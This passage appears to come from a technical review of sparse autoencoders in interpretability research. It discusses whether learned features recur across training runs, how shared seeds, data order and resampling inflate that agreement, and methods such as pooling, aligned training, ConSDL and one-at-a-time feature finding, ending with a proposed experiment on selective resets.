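An ordinary SAE with the shared starting dictionary was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed better. When archetypal SAEs started from different random dictionaries, the distance between runs fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens. It fell to about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs, so the archetypal restriction slowed convergence. These experiments cover only one class of images and one layer of a language model, without tuning the settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better elsewhere. But the original comparison can't show that they converge.

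Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" to mean agreement between runs at the end of training, and "stabilization" to mean convergence from different starting points. To measure stabilization, they recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training.

They also found that uncentered activations inflate cosine similarity. In the language model, the average cosine similarity between two k-means centers was 0.362, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to 0.002. A nonzero mean activation can therefore make unrelated features look similar, in addition to causing dead features at the start of training.

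Shared starting points are easy to miss. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection was initialized with the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match features between neighboring layers. The results of Ghosh and colleagues may have the same problem. In two of their three published examples of matched features, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If the runs did share starting weights, the table above overstates how well independent runs would agree.

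Most of these experiments also use the same data in the same order for every run, including those by Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes features easier to match. In the experiments on pruned networks, differences in data order alone could lead identical copies of a network, taken early in training, to different solutions. Changing the order could therefore reduce the share of recurring features, perhaps considerably.

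Resampling can also create false agreement between runs, which Liu calls phantom consistency. In Liu's experiments, resampling dead features raised the similarity between runs to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below that of runs without resampling. A likely reason is that both runs copied new features from similar inputs, and the copies then drifted apart as training continued. Tests of whether resets make features more reproducible should therefore measure similarity well after the last reset.

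A lenient definition of a match can greatly overstate agreement. In the 5-million-token BatchTopK run of Ghosh and colleagues, encoder and decoder matching gave the same partner for two thirds of the features, but only 2.2% passed the similarity threshold of 0.7. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics such as cancer and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Both matchings paired them because no better partner was free.

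### The case for making consistency a priority

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential test of an SAE. If features don't recur, the laborious work of interpreting thousands of them has to start again with each new SAE. Steering a model or removing knowledge by changing a feature also relies on that feature being more than an accident of one run. And when a developer trains an SAE on private data, recurrence is one of the few signs outsiders have that its features are not artifacts.

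Song and colleagues' measure, PW-MCC, is the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching. In the three-feature example, it is (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.60. The best TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80, which they take as evidence that high consistency is achievable. This figure is favorable because they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. It also can't be compared directly with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because an average can be high even if many features fall below a strict threshold.

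A language model rated the similarity of matched features' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. A high cosine therefore usually means two features respond to similar things.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect consistency. If a TopK SAE reconstructs its data perfectly and no two sparse codes give the same output, then enough suitable data determine the dictionary completely, apart from the order and scale of its features. But the number of examples in the theorem is

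$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

for $n$ features with $k$ active at a time. With 16 features and 3 active, this is 940,800. With 16,384 features and 64 active, it has more than 360 digits. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly either, so the theorem says little about whether their features should recur.

In artificial data with known features, consistency usually rose and fell with how well the SAE recovered those features. The exception was a dictionary with 160 features for 80 true ones. It matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed at only 0.77 because each used its spare features differently. Low consistency can therefore mean that a dictionary is too large, even when it has recovered the true features.

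Paulo and Belrose interpret their results more cautiously, regarding an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than as the model's true or complete set. Song and colleagues reply that even such a division is more useful if its features are stable across runs. They accept a single run for exploration, but want evidence of consistency before anyone relies on a feature for claims about causes or safety.

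The later version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes routinely reporting feature consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* goes further, recommending that reports include decoder similarity relative to chance, agreement between activations on new data, and a test against known features or a practical task.

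## Keeping reproducible features and retraining the rest

If features that recur across runs are more trustworthy, it seems natural to keep them, reset the others and continue training. No published work appears to have tested this within a single SAE run. The closest experiment built new dictionaries from the features of many finished runs.

### Pooling features from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from their independently trained TopK SAEs for GPT-2, adding each feature in order unless its cosine similarity with one already in the pool was 0.7 or higher. They then estimated how often each pooled feature reappeared across the source runs and built new SAEs with 16,384 features each. One version used the most reproducible features in the pool, another the least reproducible, and a third a random selection. They then trained each new SAE on about 2 million tokens, or 0.2%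 of the billion tokens used in each source run.

The version with the most reproducible features nearly matched the explained variance of an ordinary SAE, and the version with randomly selected features came close too. The version with the least reproducible features did worse than random starting weights given the same 2 million tokens. Unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, so a dictionary made only of them probably leaves much of the activation space uncovered.

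On a standard set of tests, the SAE with the most reproducible features scored slightly higher than an ordinary one on automatic interpretability (0.850 against 0.818) and on how well a single feature identifies a concept (0.673 against 0.656). It scored slightly lower on two tests of removing a concept by deleting features (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

The brief tuning also made some features less reproducible. In one example, all the selected features began with a reappearance probability of roughly 0.3 or more, and some fell below that during tuning. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less reproducible directions can still help reconstruction. If so, freezing the reproducible features would keep them reproducible but might reduce accuracy, an effect the experiment did not measure.

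Pooling differs from a reset because the replacements are finished features from other runs. It also takes far more compute, since ten source runs use ten billion tokens. Because every feature could move during tuning, the results don't show whether freezing helps. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that a single run can become this stable without losing accuracy. When they instead changed the loss to give more weight to directions with little variance, instability fell but explained variance got substantially worse.

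### Freezing the encoder to correct weak activations

Partial freezing has worked for a narrower problem, the tendency of the L1 penalty to shrink activations. Suppose a feature should have an activation of 1, and training chooses the activation $a$ that minimizes

$$(1-a)^2+c\,a$$

The minimum is at $a=1-c/2$, so a penalty of $c=0.2$ gives an activation of 0.9. The remedy is to freeze the encoder after training, so that the set of inputs that activate each feature doesn't change. The decoder and a scale factor for each feature then train without the penalty. In this example, a scale factor of 1.11 would correct the error.

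On SAEs with 2,048 features trained on Pythia-70M, this method reduced squared reconstruction error by about 9%. It also closed 24% of the gap in perplexity (a measure of next-word prediction error) between the original model and the same model running on SAE reconstructions. Continuing ordinary training on the same 100 million tokens reduced the reconstruction error by only 0.2%.

The encoder had to be frozen because, when it was trained too, many more features became active on each token, with no penalty to limit their number. The decoder vectors barely rotated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 to their old values, so this kind of tuning probably has little effect on which features recur.

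### Features with no unique version

Resets can't make some features reproducible, because different versions fit the data equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrate this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each input is the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

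Although SAE activations can't be negative, three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any vector in a plane. Rotating all three by the same angle gives another set that works equally well. After a 60-degree rotation, every new direction is 60 degrees from its nearest old one, a cosine of 0.5, so none match. Resetting and retraining them would just produce another such set.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 25% figure, though. If each run learned three evenly spaced directions in the plane at a random rotation, a feature would have a match above 0.7 about 76% of the time, and more often if there were more directions. The learned features therefore probably also contain parts of the other 80.

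Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true features with a more elaborate method. They selected inputs that activated exactly one unstable feature, subtracted what the other features explained, and grouped the remainders into 20 clusters. Using the cluster centers as new decoder vectors brought the dictionary much closer to the true one. But when they froze these vectors and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not improve. A method like the 2015 algorithm, which keeps a reset only when it lowers the loss, might therefore have rejected the better features.

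In GPT-2, the ambiguous region would have to be much larger than a plane, because the unstable features have an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also describe other runs' unstable features well. This fits the idea that different runs divide up the same region differently, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

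### Four kinds of unstable feature

A feature may fail to recur for at least four reasons, and a reset has a different effect in each case.

| Kind of feature | Why it doesn't recur | Effect of a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | It is still moving toward a direction that other runs also find | Wastes the progress it has made |
| Stuck | Training has settled on a poor arrangement | Can help if the new values lead to a better one |
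| Non-identifiable | Many arrangements fit the data equally well | Replaces one arrangement with another |
| Artifactual | It doesn't correspond to anything in the activations | Loses little, but the replacement may be no better |

Undertrained features are probably common early in a run, as they seem to have been at 50 million tokens in Lim and colleagues' experiments.

Stuck features are the best candidates for a reset. Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, studied them in an older algorithm that learns a dictionary without an encoder. The test data had 48 true features in 32 dimensions, with two features in each data vector. Of ten runs from random starts, four recovered 46 of the 48 features and six recovered 44.

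The missing features came in pairs, and for each pair the dictionary contained one vector halfway between the two and a duplicate of some other feature. This arrangement is stable, so further training doesn't fix it. Moving the duplicate to where a feature is missing can repair it, much as k-means can move a surplus center to a crowded area. Schnass replaces one of two very similar vectors with a candidate calculated from the reconstruction errors. On artificial data, this always recovered all the features, and it did better than random replacement or none. This result is the closest to a direct success for selective resets in dictionary learning.

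Recurrence would be a bad test for finding these stuck features. Both copies of a duplicated feature match the same feature in another run, so both look stable. A vector halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which also passes the usual threshold of 0.7. Freezing recurring features would then make these errors permanent, as it did in the ten-component example for every bad component that passed the test.

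Similarity to other features in the dictionary also needs care as a test for what to reset. Crowded features, which have close neighbors in the dictionary, tend to be more stable, so resetting them in general would be a mistake. But near-duplicates were rare in the SAEs of Lim and colleagues, so a rule that resets only near-duplicates would leave most crowded features alone.

### Aligned training

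Artifactual features can show up as a mismatch between encoder and decoder. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, measure this with the inner product of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. In ordinary SAEs, the scores form two groups, and Brzozowski and Chung argue that the features in the group near zero are artifacts. The score correlates at 0.65 with how closely a feature matches one in another SAE, but only at 0.32 with automatic interpretability, so it is a rough guide to whether a particular feature is meaningful.

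They don't reset features with low scores. Aligned training fixes every score at 1 from the beginning by calculating the encoder vector from a trainable vector $A_i$ and the decoder vector $d_i$:

$$e_i=A_i+\frac{1-A_i\cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i$$

If $d_i=(1,0)$ and $A_i=(0.3,0.5)$, the encoder vector becomes $(1,0.5)$. With zero biases, an input of $(2,0)$ gives an activation of 2, and the feature reconstructs the input exactly.

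On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned training improved reconstruction at matched sparsity and made features more similar across seeds. It also cut dead features from about 20% to nearly zero in ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features. Some of the gain in similarity may come from fewer dead features, which can keep nearly random directions and lower the average. The constraint doesn't solve the problem of features in a shared plane, because any direction in the plane can have a score of 1.

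### Sparse coding for each input

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace part of the instability to the encoder. An ordinary SAE calculates all its activations in a single step, and errors in these activations then distort the updates to the dictionary. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each input $x$, it searches for the best non-negative activations under the current dictionary:

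$$z=\arg\min_{z\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x-W_{\text{dec}}z-b\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

It then keeps the features that are active in this solution and recalculates their activations without the L1 penalty, which corrects the shrinkage. With these values fixed, it updates the dictionary. A further penalty discourages similar features from being active together.

In one of their tests on artificial data, they froze the dictionaries of trained TopK SAEs and searched for better activations, which shows how much an SAE could gain from changing only how it calculates activations. They measured dictionary quality as the average cosine similarity with the true features, and activation accuracy as the average correlation with the true activations.

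| True features | Dictionary quality | Activation accuracy, SAE encoder | Activation accuracy, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Better activations help only when the dictionary is already good. ConSDL uses the search throughout training and recovered both the dictionary and the activations almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

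On activations from four image and language models, dictionary similarity across seeds was 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE, and activation similarity was 35.9% higher. Compared with the best SAE on each measure, the gains were 1.9% and 13.3%. Reconstruction quality was similar.

The search in ConSDL works poorly without the extra steps. For dictionaries of 12,288 features on Pythia-160M, the search alone left 9,767 features dead and gave a similarity of only 0.29 across seeds. Recalculating the activations raised similarity to 0.84, but 3,191 features were duplicates. Adding the penalty on similar features removed all the duplicates and lowered similarity slightly, to 0.81. This is the better result, because duplicates can make two dictionaries look more alike.

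The search makes training more expensive, and Choi and colleagues have tested it only on relatively small models.

### Finding one feature at a time

Christie, Moscoso and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Atom Refinement*, avoid training a whole dictionary together. ("Atom" is another word for a feature.) If there are $K$ true features, their algorithm finds one of them as follows:

1. Choose a random direction.
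2. Find the fraction $1/K$ of the data vectors with the largest inner products with it.
3. Average these vectors and scale the result to length one.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the direction stops changing.

A random direction is slightly closer to some features than to others. The selected data contain the closest feature a little more often than the rest, so their average moves toward that feature, and the next selection contains it even more often. In a test with 300 perpendicular features, three per data vector, the best cosine similarity rose from between 0.15 and 0.30 to about 0.99 in three rounds.

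Each run finds a random feature, so recovering all of them is like collecting a full set of coupons. The probability of success is at least $1-e^{-t}$ after

$$R\ge K(\ln K+t)$$

runs. For 500 features, $K\ln K$ is about 3,100, and one experiment found the last feature on run 3,235. For 16,384 features it would be about 159,000 runs, though each run is simple. This is the advantage of partial restarts in an extreme form, since a failed draw costs only one feature.

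The proof requires perpendicular features, activations of exactly 0 or 1, and data that contain every possible combination of $s$ features once. The algorithm also worked in experiments with overlapping features, up to 300 in 30 dimensions. Real activations are much less regular, and some features are far more common than others, so most runs might find the common ones.

Greedy MOD, an earlier method from the same line of work, does train a whole dictionary. It finds most features in one run, then pools and clusters the results of several runs to get the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues also pool features from many runs, but keep the ones that recur most often.

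The averaging step might also improve resampling, since a single input usually contains several features. Averaging many similar inputs would strengthen the features they share and weaken the others.

### Reproducible features can still be wrong

These methods aim for agreement between runs, which is only useful if the features the runs share are real. In Choi and colleagues' artificial tests, the similarity of dictionaries between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with how well they matched the true dictionary, across methods and settings. But this correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show that any individual feature is real.

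Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect real features to recur. They assume that each representation is a sum of at most $K$ "atomic" features from a fixed dictionary. If the inputs cover enough combinations of features, the dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

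Real SAEs are too small to contain every feature, and they learn from limited data. A second theorem covers this case. It guarantees that a dictionary of size $m$ with nearly the lowest possible loss recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, the features are ordered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. Common features should therefore appear in SAEs of every size above some minimum, and in SAEs trained on different data.

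Peng and colleagues tested whether features recur across sparse autoencoders (SAEs), using two large models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal components, which depend heavily on the data, mostly had no matches.

The theory assumes that no combination of up to $2K$ features can cancel out. This excludes the shared plane, where any three features can. The theory may therefore describe the features that recur without explaining why others don't recur.

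A feature can also be reproducible and wrong. If trees and sidewalks nearly always appear together, a small dictionary can save space by using a single feature for both, and every run might learn it. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures "molecules". One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE responded both to mathematical transformations and to the *Transformers* films, while larger SAEs had separate features for these meanings. Comparing SAEs of different sizes could reveal molecules that comparing seeds at one size might not.

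Training can also fail in the same way from every seed. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ReLU SAEs (20 seeds in each of ten settings) on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full dictionary. The typical true feature had a best match of only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.34 for random directions. The SAEs also used 10 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained.

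In the best setting for dictionaries of 256 features, doubling the training time raised the typical match only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with ordinary small batches also failed to recover the dictionary, though a third of them had too few features to do so. The final loss and these summary figures varied little across seeds, which is evidence that failure can be reproducible. Plascencia doesn't report whether different seeds learned the same individual features, so the results don't show whether wrong features are reproducible too.

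Resets would probably not help here, since 20 full restarts led to the same kind of solution in every setting. Doubling the dictionary to 512 features helped more, but in one setting it raised the share of true features recovered from 0.1% to only 3.6%, which is still very low.

### A direct test

A direct test of selective resets would train an SAE partway, copy it, and continue each copy in a different way.

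| Condition | Features to reset | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | None | Trainable |
| Random resets | A random selection of live features | Trainable |
| Selective resets with freezing | Unstable features | Stable ones frozen |
| Selective resets without freezing | Unstable features | Trainable |
| Freezing alone | None | Stable ones frozen |
| Full restarts | All | – |

The partial resets should all replace the same number of features and use the same kind of new values. Features between the stable and unstable groups would stay trainable throughout. This matters because about 38% of features were in this middle group in the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues. Freezing should cover a feature's encoder vector, bias and decoder vector, as well as the shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$. Even then, a new feature with a higher score can push a frozen feature out of the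 top $k$ in a TopK SAE, changing when the frozen feature activates.

An equal-compute comparison has to count the compute used to find the unstable features. If this takes ten additional runs, continued training should get as many extra tokens as those runs used, and full restarts should get several attempts. The single-run predictor of Lim and colleagues would need less compute. When they fitted it on one run and applied it to another, it did almost exactly as well as a predictor fitted on the second run. Fitting it to predict final stability from early statistics would require a few complete runs beforehand, but the same predictor could then serve many experiments.

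The first tests should use artificial data, where the true features are known. They should be moderately difficult, like the 6,144-feature experiments by Choi and colleagues, where TopK SAEs recovered much of the dictionary but left room for improvement. Adding a group of features that lie in a shared plane would show whether a method wastes resets on them. The main score should be the share of true features with their own match above 0.95, because a threshold of 0.7 would accept a vector halfway between two features.

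A second round could use GPT-2 and measure explained variance, next-word prediction and the number of duplicates. Testing reproducibility would require runs with new seeds, because the frozen features match those in the selection runs by design. Each repetition should also select its own stable features, since two SAEs that share frozen features will automatically agree on them.

If selective resets do no better than random ones, then recurrence is a poor guide to which features need replacing. If they do better only when the stable features are not frozen, those features probably need to adjust to the retrained ones. If continued training does just as well, most of the unstable features either were undertrained or would not improve with a reset.

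Any gain in reconstruction on GPT-2 would probably be small. About 1,600 of the 16,384 features were unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting. Even if these features contributed nothing and a reset made all of them useful, the effect would be like enlarging the dictionary by about 11%. Detecting such a difference would take many repetitions.
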